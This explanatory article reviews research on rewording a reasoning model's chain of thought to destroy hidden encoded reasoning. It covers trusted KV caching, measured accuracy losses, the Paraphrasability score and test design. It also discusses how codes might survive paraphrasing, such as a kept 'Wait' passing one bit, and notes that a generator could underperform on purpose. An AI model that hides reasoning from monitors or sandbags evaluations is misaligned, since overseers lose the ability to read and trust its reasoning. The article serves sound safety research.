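Open-weight models do not have these restrictions. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says anyone running its open-weight gpt-oss models can read their raw reasoning. A hosted service can offer similar access. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes a test feature that lets customers supply the chain of thought for the model's latest message.

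Open-weight models also seem not to notice the replacement. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* warned four of them that someone might have altered their reasoning, then reworded it in half of the cases. The models' guesses about which traces had changed were mostly no better than chance. This helps deployers, because a generator that noticed the rewording might behave differently. Leading closed models might be better at noticing, but the researchers lacked the access needed to test them.

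A customer of a closed model who wants the full loop has to either persuade the provider to offer it or switch to an open-weight model.

### Replacing stored values instead of words

A developer with full access to a model could also leave the wording of its reasoning unchanged and change what the model retrieves from earlier text. Schulz calls this trusted KV caching. Each layer of the model stores a key and a value for every token. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with the stored keys to find relevant earlier tokens, then uses their values.

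In Schulz's proposal, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and assumes that this copy does not encode its reasoning. The copy and the generator run side by side on the same text. The generator writes each new token, but when it attends to earlier tokens, it uses the copy's keys and values instead of its own.

Suppose the generator in the divisor problem has learnt to use "leaves" as a signal. Normally, the values it stores for that word could include the hidden meaning for later use. The frozen copy never learnt the code, so its stored values reflect only the ordinary meaning of "leaves". The text stays as the generator wrote it, so it keeps the hedge words and numbers that rewording can lose.

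The protection isn't complete, because the generator still chooses the words and can still recover the earlier words from the copy's values. Schulz notes that a code could survive if the generator can decode it in a single pass through its layers. A code in which one word stands for one number might well be simple enough for that, so rewording may work better against the simplest codes, while trusted KV caching looks more promising against elaborate ones, in which each hidden step builds on the one before.

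The extra computation comes mainly from the frozen copy, which is as large as the generator and would roughly double the computation needed for each new token. Schulz expects no extra delay, because the two models run at the same time. The bigger obstacle is that the developer has to use the copy's keys and values throughout reinforcement learning so that the generator learns to work with them, which means the method can't simply be added to a finished model. Schulz argues that the generator loses no ability at the start of that training, when it is identical to the copy. But Schulz presented the method without experiments, so it is unclear how much performance the generator would lose by the end.

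## How much task performance is lost

The measured losses from rewording range from almost nothing to about 13 percentage points, depending on the task, the model and how much of the text the paraphraser changes. No published experiment seems to have tested a leading model while a trusted model reworded each segment of its reasoning as it worked. Researchers have instead reworded finished answers, reworded a reasoning trace once and let the model continue from it, or trained a model on reworded traces.

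### Rewording a finished answer

The earliest figures come from Roger and Greenblatt, who scored answers by how often a GPT-4 judge preferred them to a reference answer. When GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded answers that contained no hidden message, the score on general instructions fell by 8%, both for GPT-4's answers and for GPT-3.5-Turbo's own. The loss was therefore not only due to a weaker model rewording a stronger model's answers. On maths questions, the fall was very small compared with the gap between the two models.

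The maths result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the judge rated only how good the explanation looked. Roger and Greenblatt did not score accuracy because a paraphraser can easily copy a final answer such as "C".

The tests also ended after the paraphrasing, with no model continuing from the new text, so a small mistake that the judge missed had no further effect. In the loop, the same mistake could cause errors in every later segment the generator writes. These figures are therefore a better guide to rewording a final reply, or a message between agents, than to rewording reasoning.

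### Rewording part of a trace

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had a model continue from reworded reasoning, and accuracy hardly changed. But their samples averaged four sentences, while a modern reasoning model may write thousands of words. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*

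The researchers tested nine open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used 600 maths competition problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had already solved. They cut each correct reasoning trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. A separate model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, then reworded everything before the cut, under instructions to keep all the information and the order of the steps. The original model continued from the reworded text eight times, and passed if at least five of the eight answers were right.

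For comparison, the researchers also altered the traces in six other ways, such as inserting a false mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models recovered from nearly all of these changes, and scores stayed high overall. On the maths problems, rewording caused the most consistent drop in correctness, although the researchers had classed it as one of only two benign changes. In science and logic, the irrelevant insertions did the most damage, and rewording caused smaller but noticeable drops in some models. Changes near the start of a trace did more harm than later ones, and the smallest model was the least robust.

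The other changes affected only the last step before the cut, whereas rewording replaced everything up to it. A model given one false statement after forty sound steps still has those forty steps in its own words, but a model given reworded reasoning has none of its own wording left. The result therefore does not show that a reworded sentence is worse for a model than a false one. It is still relevant because the loop also leaves a generator with none of its own wording.

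The choice of problems makes the size of the loss hard to judge. Every model had already solved every problem, so rewording couldn't raise the score, and the loss might be larger on harder problems. But a model that solves a problem once may fail on another attempt without any rewording, so rewording didn't cause every failure. The paraphraser was also at least as large as every generator, whereas a deployer would usually have a weaker paraphraser.

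Some of the rewordings changed the meaning. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare 100 reworded traces from each subject with the originals, and it classified 98% of the science traces, 93% of the maths traces and 92% of the logic traces as equivalent. The science traces mostly applied standard formulas. The maths and logic traces contained more intricate derivations, and the paraphraser occasionally lost or altered a detail in them.

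Even rare errors accumulate when a paraphraser rewords a trace segment by segment. If it had a 1% chance of changing a step in each segment, about 18% of traces with 20 segments would contain at least one changed step. Von Recum and colleagues reworded each trace only once. Their closest test of repeated changes inserted up to five wrong steps into logic traces, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. Accuracy barely changed for the strongest models, but it fell from 95% to 88% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 63% to 46% for the smallest one.

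### How rewording removes doubt

Most rewordings kept the meaning, and von Recum and colleagues think much of the loss came from a change of tone. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with phrases such as "Wait" or "let me check", and they often find their mistakes when they do. When one model read the false fact that the researchers had planted, it wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the original problem.

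To measure this, the researchers had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after a change expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In unaltered traces, the share of sentences expressing doubt was 0.153, or about three in 20. It rose sharply after most of the other changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording lowered the share to about half the usual level, with 0.068 in the reworded text and 0.076 in what the model wrote next.

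In one example, the original trace began "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" and included a passage on whether there might be a simpler way than splitting a number into its digits. The paraphrase began "To solve this problem, I need to find a two-digit number" and simply called the number N. It kept nearly all the mathematics but no longer sounded like someone thinking aloud. Language models tend to continue text in the same style, so after a paraphrase that expresses no doubt, the model is less likely to write "Wait". It continues in the same assured tone and misses errors it might otherwise have caught.

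The evidence that lost doubt causes the drop in accuracy is only moderate. Traces that reached the right answer contained slightly more doubt, but that is a correlation. In a more direct test on the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" just after the reworded text raised the share of problems that models passed by 3.0 percentage points when the cut came at 10% of the trace, 2.0 points at 30%, 1.5 points at 50%, and only about 0.2 points at 70% and 90%. There was no matching test on unaltered traces, so an extra "Wait" may help any trace a little.

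Keeping the original doubts may work better, because a single "Wait" prompts one check, while the reworded text discourages checking for much longer. The paraphraser's instructions asked for every piece of information but did not mention hedges or self-corrections, and a deployer could instruct it to keep those too. This would weaken security, because if the paraphraser always keeps a "Wait", the generator can pass on one bit by including or omitting it.

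Rewording also changes how a model processes the text internally. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these distinguished reworded traces from original ones with up to 99.6% accuracy. The open-weight models in the detection study described earlier mostly could not report whether someone had reworded their reasoning, so a model's internal activity may reflect a difference that the model cannot report. But the classifiers may be detecting only a harmless difference in style.

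### Shorter traces, and two models that wrote more

Rewording shortened traces by an average of 22% to 62% in seven of the nine models, which is consistent with the models checking their work less.

The way von Recum and colleagues measured length may exaggerate this effect. They excluded the text the experiment had inserted from each new trace before comparing its length with the original's. That text was a single step for most changes, but for rewording it would be the whole beginning of the trace. The five cuts fall halfway through on average, so a model that continued exactly as before would seem to have shortened its trace by 50%.

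The evidence is cleaner at the earliest cut, where the paraphraser had replaced only about a tenth of the trace. In four out of five models, the traces still became 59% to 61% shorter. The counting method could account for about 10 percentage points of that reduction. The remaining reduction suggests that a small amount of reworded text near the start can make a model stop much sooner.

The traces of the other two models grew. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote 331% more after rewording, but it wrote 390% to 625% more after each of the other six changes, so it seems to write more whenever it has to resume from an altered trace. The growth in Llama-Nemotron-8B's traces is harder to explain, because they grew more after rewording (238%) than after any other change, including the irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph. A deployer therefore can't assume that a generator will write less after rewording, or that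 a longer trace means it is handling the rewording well.

### Losses in agents

A larger loss has appeared in models that went on reasoning for just as long, so lost doubt and early stopping do not fully explain the loss. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, studied open-weight models working as agents. In one task, the agent had to choose a rescue plan within limits on cost, number of sites, reliability and risk. Its tools returned simulation results and then a weather update that replaced earlier information.

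Hristov stopped runs partway through and replaced the model's earlier reasoning with a paraphrase that had 90% to 110% of the original word count. The model then continued separately from the original and the paraphrase. The amount of later reasoning hardly changed, with a median difference of 0.7%. But the number of runs that ended with exactly the right answer fell from 68 out of 69 (99%) to 59 out of 69 (86%).

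This is the largest loss in these experiments, but it is based on only nine runs. Grading also required the final answer to match the expected text exactly, so a run could fail despite correct reasoning. Hristov included the test to find out whether rewording alone makes later reasoning shorter, but did not establish what caused the failures.

The project's early drafts show one way it could happen. In a vaccine-planning task, the agent needed a binding price quote of no more than $1 million, and at first it had only estimates. While developing the method, Hristov found two rewrites that had turned an estimate into a binding quote. An agent that read such a rewrite would think it had met a condition it had not yet checked. In a maths problem, a model usually has several chances to notice a slip like this because later steps stop making sense, but an agent choosing between plans may never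 notice it.

Much heavier rewriting did less harm. In Hristov's main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol condensed the earlier reasoning into short notes on the state of the task. One passage went from 152 words to 41, but still listed the conditions the agent had not yet checked, the option it had ruled out and its planned next step. Across six models, 165 of 174 runs succeeded with the original reasoning and 166 of 174 with the notes.

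Notes with a quarter of the words worked better than a full-length paraphrase. One likely reason is that Hristov checked the notes before using them. GPT-5.6 Sol, in a separate call, looked for any lost fact, doubt or rejected option, and Hristov left out runs whose notes failed. This excluded nine of the 72 starting points, and errors in the agents' own actions excluded another five. The two experiments also used different sets of runs, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that keeping the right facts may matter more than staying close to the original text.

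The notes also made models check their work less, as would be expected if the notes left out the models' doubts. In a coding test, Hristov gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a program it had already written, along with the results of some public tests, and looked at how much it reasoned before submitting. Among its successful runs, 11 of 18 included a long check when the model had its original reasoning, and none did when it had the notes. Yet DeepSeek and a second model, Laguna S 2.1, solved 33 of 36 cases with or without the notes. Skipping another check does no harm when the program is already correct, and Hristov could not tell whether checking less would let errors through in less favourable cases.

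Hristov's last test is the closest to a deployed loop. Four agents worked on 50 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a standard test set. A compressor rewrote each new block of reasoning before the agent's next request, but left blocks of 12 words or fewer, and any it failed to shorten, in the agent's own wording. The compressor was either GPT-5.6 Luna or the agent's own model, and it saw only the block and the name of the action that followed. The agents had no special training to work with rewritten reasoning.

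| Model | Solved with original reasoning | Solved with GPT-5.6 Luna's rewrites | Solved with the model's own rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32 | 32 | 29 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30 | 31 | 30 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 29 | 32 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31 | 32 | 31 |

Only one of the eight combinations did worse than the original. But with 50 tasks and a single run of each, a real loss of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed, and Hristov does not claim that quality held up. The compressor was meant to shorten the reasoning, and Hristov did not measure how much hidden information survived. Still, the test shows that an agent can do long practical work while another model keeps rewriting its reasoning, without any obvious collapse in performance.

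### Training a model on reworded reasoning

When performance falls after rewording, it is hard to tell whether the paraphraser destroyed something useful or just gave the model unfamiliar text. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) tried to separate the two explanations by training a model to reason in the reworded style from the start.

Anthropic took 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. It then trained one copy of the base model, which is the model before it has learnt to reason at length, on the original traces and another on the reworded ones. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the two copies' accuracy was very close over 1,500 attempts. Copies trained to give no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did badly, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

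The result also held for four weaker base models. They scored much lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores were similar whether they had learnt from original or reworded traces. Anthropic found a larger loss when it cut the traces into pieces and reworded each piece separately. The style then varied from piece to piece, and the smaller models lost the most performance. A deployer who rewords reasoning by segment risks the same loss, because a paraphraser given only one piece at a time has difficulty keeping the style consistent.

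In this experiment, the paraphraser had to follow rules that made the wording more standard, and some of its changes were clumsy. In one trace, the original model wrote "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation". The paraphraser changed this to "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation", although the computation was correct. The model trained on such traces learned to say "This is wrong" often, once to reject a correct value for a cosine. Rewording made the doubts blunter here but removed many of them in von Recum and colleagues' experiment, so its effect on doubt evidently depends on the paraphraser and its instructions.

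The trained model wrote its own reasoning without interruption, so the experiment doesn't measure how much performance a deployer would lose by paraphrasing the reasoning during use. Anthropic had considered testing this by having a paraphraser reword each paragraph before the model continued. In an exploratory trial, asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, a layout it wasn't used to, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7% even without paraphrasing. A deployer may be able to avoid some of this loss, because software can stop the model at the end of a step without asking it to change its format.

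Anthropic has repeated the training test on two much stronger models, and in both cases the copy trained on reworded traces scored about as well as one trained on the originals. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic used 11,000 maths traces and tested the trained copies on AIME 2025, a harder competition. The paraphraser was a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions that made it less likely to copy large chunks. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, Anthropic used 9,000 traces and one of its own maths tests. Both tests used traces from before the end of training, none of which involved tools.

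In its risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the result should extend beyond maths, because maths is one of the subjects in which encoded reasoning would help a model most. This argument is reasonable for encoding, but it is less informative about how much performance is lost to paraphrasing, since a paraphraser can also drop or change details unrelated to hidden codes.

### How much encoded reasoning a small gap can hide

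If the copy trained on paraphrased traces does almost as well as the copy trained on the originals, the original wording can't have contributed much to performance, unless the paraphraser preserved the information encoded in it. Fabien Roger used this comparison in his 2025 experiment to put a rough limit on how much of the model's accuracy could depend on encoded reasoning.

Suppose encoded reasoning adds E percentage points of accuracy, and rewording destroys a share d of that gain. The accuracy gap g between the two copies is then at least d × E, so E is at most g/d. After reading the paraphrases, Roger thought they had broken at least 20% of any link between wording and hidden meaning. Taking d = 0.2 makes E at most five times the gap. He put the limit at about 7 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. Written reasoning had raised the model's accuracy by more than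 50 points, so encoded reasoning could account for at most about a seventh of the benefit.

The limit depends heavily on the size of the gap. Roger said that a gap of about 5 points in a later model would worry him a lot. Five times that is 25 points, half of a 50-point benefit.

The weakest part of the argument is the 20% figure, which is a judgement, not a measurement. If the paraphraser destroyed only 5% of the encoded reasoning, the multiplier would be 20 and the limit would be 28 points. A paraphraser might destroy even less if it always replaced a given phrase with the same new one, because the model could learn the new form of the code during training. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) found in its tests that mild rewording often left hidden information in place. More aggressive rewording weakened the hidden information,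 but in 12% to 24% of summaries it also damaged content that mattered to a decision.

Anthropic tried to prevent a fixed translation by using standard wording and having the paraphraser choose words with some randomness. The later tests also used a paraphraser that copied less, which helps. But the gap itself is uncertain because, with 1,500 attempts, chance can move each accuracy figure by about a point, and the calculation multiplies any such error by five.

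Roger also acknowledged that the benefits of reasoning may not be spread evenly along the trace. If a few plain sentences produced most of the 50-point gain, a model could encode much of the remaining text and lose little accuracy when a paraphraser destroyed the encoding. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the model encodes little of its reasoning.

A small performance gap is evidence against useful encoded reasoning, but a large gap is not strong evidence for it, because performance can also drop for other reasons. The blocks in Anthropic's trial lowered the model's performance by 7% without removing any encoded reasoning.

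### Whether a model can get used to rewording

Anthropic's training test suggests that most of the loss on maths disappears once a model is used to paraphrased reasoning, since a model trained on the reworded style did almost as well as one trained on the original. In deployment, the model generating the reasoning would also need to learn to continue after being interrupted and having its words replaced.

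Some researchers already train models to work in a similar way, mainly to save memory and computation on long problems. *InftyThink* (2025) cut long reasoning traces into fragments, used another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to summarise each one, and trained a model on the fragments and summaries together. The trained model learnt to reason for a while, write a summary, and continue from the summary without the earlier text. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to work the same way.

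*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) trains a model to reason in fixed-size chunks, such as 8,000 tokens, without writing summaries. At the end of each chunk, the software clears the context except for a short piece, for example the last few tokens, which it uses to start the next chunk. Since the model loses everything else, it learns to put whatever it will need next into that piece.

A generator trained this way would have learned to continue without its earlier wording, and the one in *InftyThink* was trained on another model's summaries. But in use, all of these models continue from text they wrote themselves, which could carry a code from one chunk to the next. None of the methods puts a weaker outside model between the chunks, so they show how a developer might prepare a generator for the loop, but not how much accuracy would remain if a trusted paraphraser rewrote the text.

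Readers of the forum version of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* suggested more direct experiments. One was to train Claude to solve problems while a paraphraser constantly changed its reasoning. Claude would get used to the rewording, but it could also learn a code that survives that paraphraser, which is why Schulz would rather keep the paraphraser out of training. Another suggestion, which avoids much of this problem, was to train the model on its own traces, cut into chunks but not reworded, and add the paraphraser only afterwards. The model would then be accustomed to the interruptions without having seen the paraphraser's wording.

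No one seems to have published results from either. Hristov's coding agents managed without any training, which suggests that some models may not need it. Training can probably remove the loss caused by unfamiliar style and layout, but it can't help a generator recover a fact that the paraphraser has dropped or changed, because the generator no longer has the original. That part of the loss depends on the paraphraser.

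### Which tasks lose most

Roger and Greenblatt expected rewording to reduce performance only slightly on tasks where a large model's main advantage is having good ideas and stating them clearly, such as programming, planning, maths, medicine and law. They expected larger losses on tasks where the exact wording matters, such as writing poetry or making a text clearer.

If the paraphraser rewords only the reasoning and not the final reply, the wording of a poem is safer than this suggests. But models often write drafts in their reasoning. The paraphraser would reword any verse, contract clause or code drafted there, and the generator would have to finish its work from the altered version.

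Paraphrasing seems to hurt planning more than Roger and Greenblatt expected. Performance on Hristov's planning tasks fell by about 13 percentage points. Those tasks depended on keeping many small facts straight, such as which limits applied, which figures were final and which options the agent had already rejected. Paraphrasing is most likely to hurt tasks in which one changed detail can spoil the result without making anything else look wrong. These would include much of the work companies give agents, such as handling accounts or changing server settings, though no one appears to have tested paraphrasing on them.

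Tasks that require a model to find its own mistakes are also at risk, because a paraphraser may remove the doubts that lead the model to check its work. In competition maths, for example, a model often has to abandon its first attempt. Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording lowered correctness on these problems more consistently than any other change they made.

A generator's style can make any of these tasks harder. Weaker models have trouble with compact traces, and Luo and colleagues expect this trouble to grow as developers train models to use fewer tokens.

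The best models of 2026 write more compactly than the open-weight models in most of these experiments, and companies increasingly use them as agents. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of how much performance such a model loses in agent work when its reasoning is reworded. Anthropic's tests on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview covered maths without tools, and measured the effect of training on reworded traces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no section on paraphrasing. The closest evidence is Hristov's study of open-weight agents, which found a loss of 13 points in one experiment and almost none in another.

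## Testing the loss on one's own tasks

Published losses vary too much for a deployer to use one as an estimate, so the loss has to be measured on the generator's own tasks. Comparing accuracy with and without rewording shows the size of the loss but not its cause. Accuracy may fall because the software interrupts the generator, the new text is in an unfamiliar style, the paraphraser has lost some content, or rewording has destroyed encoded reasoning that the generator was using. A loss from the last cause means the safeguard is working, but a deployer can fix much of the loss from the first three.

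### Four runs on the same tasks

Running the generator four times on the same tasks, with one change each time, separates some of these causes.

| Run | What the generator continues from | What a drop from the run above may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Its own reasoning, written without a break | This is the starting point |
| Split | Its own reasoning, which the software stops after each segment and hands back unchanged | Harm from interruption, or a software fault |
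| Self-reworded | Segments that a second copy of the generator has reworded | Unfamiliar style, lost content or destroyed encoding |
| Trusted | Segments that the trusted model has reworded | More lost content, a less familiar style, or destroyed encoding that the generator's copy had kept |

Suppose the four runs score 90%, 90%, 89% and 86%. Of the 4 points lost in total, splitting causes none, rewording by a strong model causes 1, and switching to the weaker paraphraser causes the other 3. This deployer should try a more capable trusted model or better instructions before changing the segment length.

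The split run should barely reduce performance, because a language model computes its next token from the preceding text, whether or not it wrote that text in one go. A drop here usually means that the software has changed the text, for example by losing a line break or adding a tag that marks the end of the reasoning. Asking the generator to write in blocks can also reduce performance, and did so by 7% in Anthropic's trial.

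The self-reworded run is harder to interpret. A strong model rarely misunderstands its own kind of reasoning, so most of the drop may come from the change in style. But it can still leave out a hedge, and a copy of the generator might recognise a code and preserve it. A small drop in this run is therefore weak evidence that the generator isn't encoding anything.

The tasks should be ones where written reasoning matters, because if the generator can do a task without it, paraphrasing will look harmless however much of the reasoning it destroys. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* used three kinds of puzzle on which a small model scored 15% to 18% without written reasoning and at least 92.5% with it. The deployer should also run the generator again without paraphrasing for comparison, and should not test only on tasks the generator has already solved, since some of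 those successes were luck.

### Telling lost content from destroyed encoding

Developers can check for lost content by rewording text that contains no hidden code, such as reasoning from an older model they trust. Any drop in performance must then come from lost content or changed style. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* did this with 2,000 ordinary summaries of loan applications, which a model used to approve or reject each loan. Heavy rewording lowered the model's accuracy from 69% to 66%.

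That average combined a small gain with a larger loss. Accuracy on loans that should have been approved rose from 71% to 74%, while accuracy on loans that should have been rejected fell from 67% to 59%. The paraphraser had blurred the facts that counted against applicants. It turned "$11,457" into "more than $11,000", and in one case it relabeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the figure. A deployer who looked only at the overall score would have missed most of the loss in accuracy, so it is worth breaking the results down by type of task and type of answer.

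Another check is to give the original and reworded traces to an outside model that could not know the generator's code. The same paper bases its measure of hidden information on this kind of comparison. If rewording lowers the generator's score by 6 points and the outside model's by 5, most of the generator's drop probably comes from missing content, because the outside model could not read the code in the first place. If the outside model's score does not drop, style or encoding is the more likely cause. The outside model has to be good enough to follow the traces, and the paper suggests trying several models of different ability.

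To test the effect of style alone, the deployer can have the generator continue another model's reasoning without rewording it. Von Recum and colleagues had models take over each other's traces 30% of the way through, after altering the traces in the ways described earlier. An 8-billion-parameter model passed 94.0% of problems when it continued its own traces, 93.8% when it continued those of QwQ-32B, a stronger model, and 90.8% when it continued those of a much weaker model. Another model's writing did not seem to be much of a problem in itself, though models trained to reason at length may all sound similar.

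A person should also read some of the paraphrases. Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 with the originals by hand. A sample that size is enough to show that a paraphraser is bad, but it can miss less frequent errors. If 3% of paraphrases contained an error, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in 100, and errors at that rate would still add up over a long trace.

Even with all these checks, a deployer can only infer that paraphrasing destroyed a hidden code, based on any performance loss that other causes don't explain. If performance doesn't drop, the reasoning could still contain a code that survived the paraphrasing.

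### The Paraphrasability score

The four runs need a full set of new answers each time. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought* proposes a cheaper check that needs no new reasoning from the generator. It takes a question, a trace and the answer the model gave, rewords the trace, and asks how likely the model now is to give the same answer. The score is:

Paraphrasability = (log p_new − log p_old) / −(log p_new + log p_old)

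Here p_old is the probability of the answer after the original trace, and p_new is its probability after the reworded one. The score is 0 if rewording doesn't change the probability, and it approaches −1 as p_new approaches 0.

Suppose the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The natural logarithms are −0.105 and −0.223. The top of the fraction is −0.118 and the bottom is 0.328, so the score is about −0.36.

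The score depends heavily on how sure the model was at first. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 is also ten points but scores only −0.14, while a fall from 0.999 to 0.99, which hardly matters in practice, scores −0.82. The score also measures whether the model keeps its answer, not whether the answer is right, so a paraphrase that leads the model to correct a mistake lowers the score. A deployer therefore can't use the score to tell how much accuracy paraphrasing loses.

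The researchers tested the score, which was designed to detect encoded reasoning, on models they had trained to encode their reasoning. For each kind of puzzle, they trained a version of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model, on 5,000 worked examples in which a fixed code replaced the numbers and key words. Healthy reasoning should score near 0, and encoded reasoning should score below 0.

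The encoding models scored lower than models trained on plain reasoning. But the signal was strongest early in training and tended to fade later, most clearly on a puzzle about finding the largest island in a grid, so a score near 0 doesn't rule out encoding. The researchers found it hard to train a model to encode and still get the answers right, which may partly explain the fading.

The effect was also small. Across two paraphrasing models and two ways of rewording, the average score for encoded reasoning was between −0.02 and −0.05. For an answer that started at 90%, a score of −0.05 means a fall to about 89%. The standard deviation across traces was 0.04 to 0.06, larger than the average effect, so a single score is very weak evidence about the trace it came from.

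The researchers compared each model's score with its score before the training, because no fixed value separates healthy reasoning from encoded reasoning. A deployer could do the same with an earlier version of the generator, but would need access to the model's token probabilities. The score is probably most useful as a low-compute check that signals when to do the longer runs.

### How many tasks the test needs

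A small test will miss a small loss. Suppose the generator scores 90% untouched, and the deployer wants to know if rewording lowers this to 88%. By the usual standards, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (its power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one. If the two runs use different tasks, the number needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

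The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. The term in square brackets measures how much the two scores vary by chance, and equals 0.09 + 0.1056, or 0.1956. The fall is 0.02, which squares to 0.0004, so each run needs about 3,800 tasks.

Using the same tasks in both runs usually needs far fewer, because a task that is easy or hard is so in both. Only the tasks whose result changes carry information. If d is the share of tasks that succeed in one run and fail in the other, the number needed is roughly:

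n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose rewording breaks 4% of tasks and rescues 2%. The score still falls by 2 points, d is 0.06, and the test needs about 1,200 tasks. The table assumes that the starting score is 90% and that rewording always rescues 2% of tasks.

| Fall to detect | Different tasks, number in each run | Same tasks in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,700 | 3,900 |
| 2 points | 3,800 | 1,200 |
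| 5 points | 680 | 280 |
| 10 points | 200 | 110 |

The reduction in tasks depends on how consistent the generator is. If its successes were pure chance, with no task harder than another, d would be about 0.196 and the test would again need about 3,800 tasks. A deployer can estimate the generator's consistency by running the untouched version twice and counting how many tasks change result. If 10% do, a test for a 2-point fall will need at least about 2,000 tasks. Several attempts at each task reduce this noise, but eight attempts at one task don't count as eight tasks.

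Few companies have thousands of realistic agent tasks with answers they can check. Hristov's coding test used 50 bugs. With two separate groups of 50 bugs and a starting score of 64%, a test would reliably detect only a fall of about 27 percentage points or more. Using the same bugs in both runs, as Hristov did, helps. A deployer with 100 tasks can check for a disastrous loss but can't credibly claim to have measured a small one.

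If the test finds no drop, the deployer should report the range of losses consistent with the result. With 1,000 shared tasks, d of 0.06 and identical scores, the true loss could still be about 1.5 points. Choosing one main comparison in advance, normally the untouched run against the trusted one, also helps limit false alarms. Testing three differences, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, gives up to a 15% chance of at least one.

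### Whether the generator notices

The test assumes that the generator reacts only to the reworded text, not to the fact that someone edited it. A generator that realised its reasoning was being edited might take extra care. It might also do worse on purpose, which its developers can't rule out because they don't fully trust it, and this would make the safeguard seem to hurt performance more than it does. In either case, the difference between the runs would partly measure the generator's reaction to being edited.

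The four open-weight models tested in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* mostly failed to detect rewording, even after a warning. They were generally only slightly better than chance at detecting larger edits, such as deleting half a trace or replacing it with another model's. Without a warning, they did no better than chance.

The researchers also told the models that one step had changed and asked them to find it. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the models located a reworded step less than 10% of the time, but they found an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. In a rare success with a reworded step, Kimi K2.5 noticed that the step began "Option D suggests" while the steps for the other options used "This means". A paraphraser that keeps a consistent style would remove such clues.

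Some closed models are better at detecting inserted reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between everyday options, such as independent or blockbuster games. They then inserted reasoning that favoured the option the model normally rejected, let the model continue, and asked whether all of the text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of the insertions and never flagged its own text. With the most helpful questioning, it detected 95%.

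The odds that Opus 4.5 noticed inserted text were nearly five times as high when another model had reworded it. If Opus 4.5 would otherwise have caught 10% of insertions, it would catch about 34% of the reworded ones. The effect was even larger for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Gemini 3 Flash didn't show it. A trusted paraphraser changes the style in the same way, so the result for open-weight models may not carry over to the closed models that deployers most want to use.

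This matters less for the test than it might seem. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue altered conversations, and the models almost never mentioned the changes. Rewording also had almost no effect on whether a model abandoned the inserted position, so noticing a change of style did not seem to affect what the models did next. However, the insertions were in the visible reply, not in the models' private reasoning. A model can also react to a change without reporting it. In 25% of cases, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice while saying that all the text was its own, although it may just have been following its own preference.

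A deployer can test whether the generator can tell when its reasoning has been reworded. After the scored runs are over, the deployer can copy them, reword the reasoning in half of the copies, and ask the generator in each copy whether the reasoning is its own. Asking during the scored runs would be a mistake, because Wang and colleagues found that a warning made models more suspicious of both altered and unaltered text. They also calculated that 327 cases are enough to distinguish a 60% rate from a 50% rate with 95% power.

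If the generator does much better than chance, the testing software may be the reason. One widely used testing tool had been adding hidden tags to some models' messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags when it explained why it thought the text was not its own. Removing the tags substantially changed how often it said the text was not its own.

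## Counting the extra computing and waiting time

Rewording adds expense and waiting time even when the generator's answers are as good as before. A deployer can estimate both in advance from the two models' prices and speeds. In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt estimated that using GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword GPT-4's output would increase the expense by 5% and the waiting time by 50%.

The 50% arises because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4 in October 2023, so it took half as long to rewrite a text as GPT-4 had taken to write it. The two models' prices differed much more than their speeds, so paraphrasing added very little cost. Roger and Greenblatt expected the added cost to stay low as long as the paraphraser was at least one generation behind the generator.

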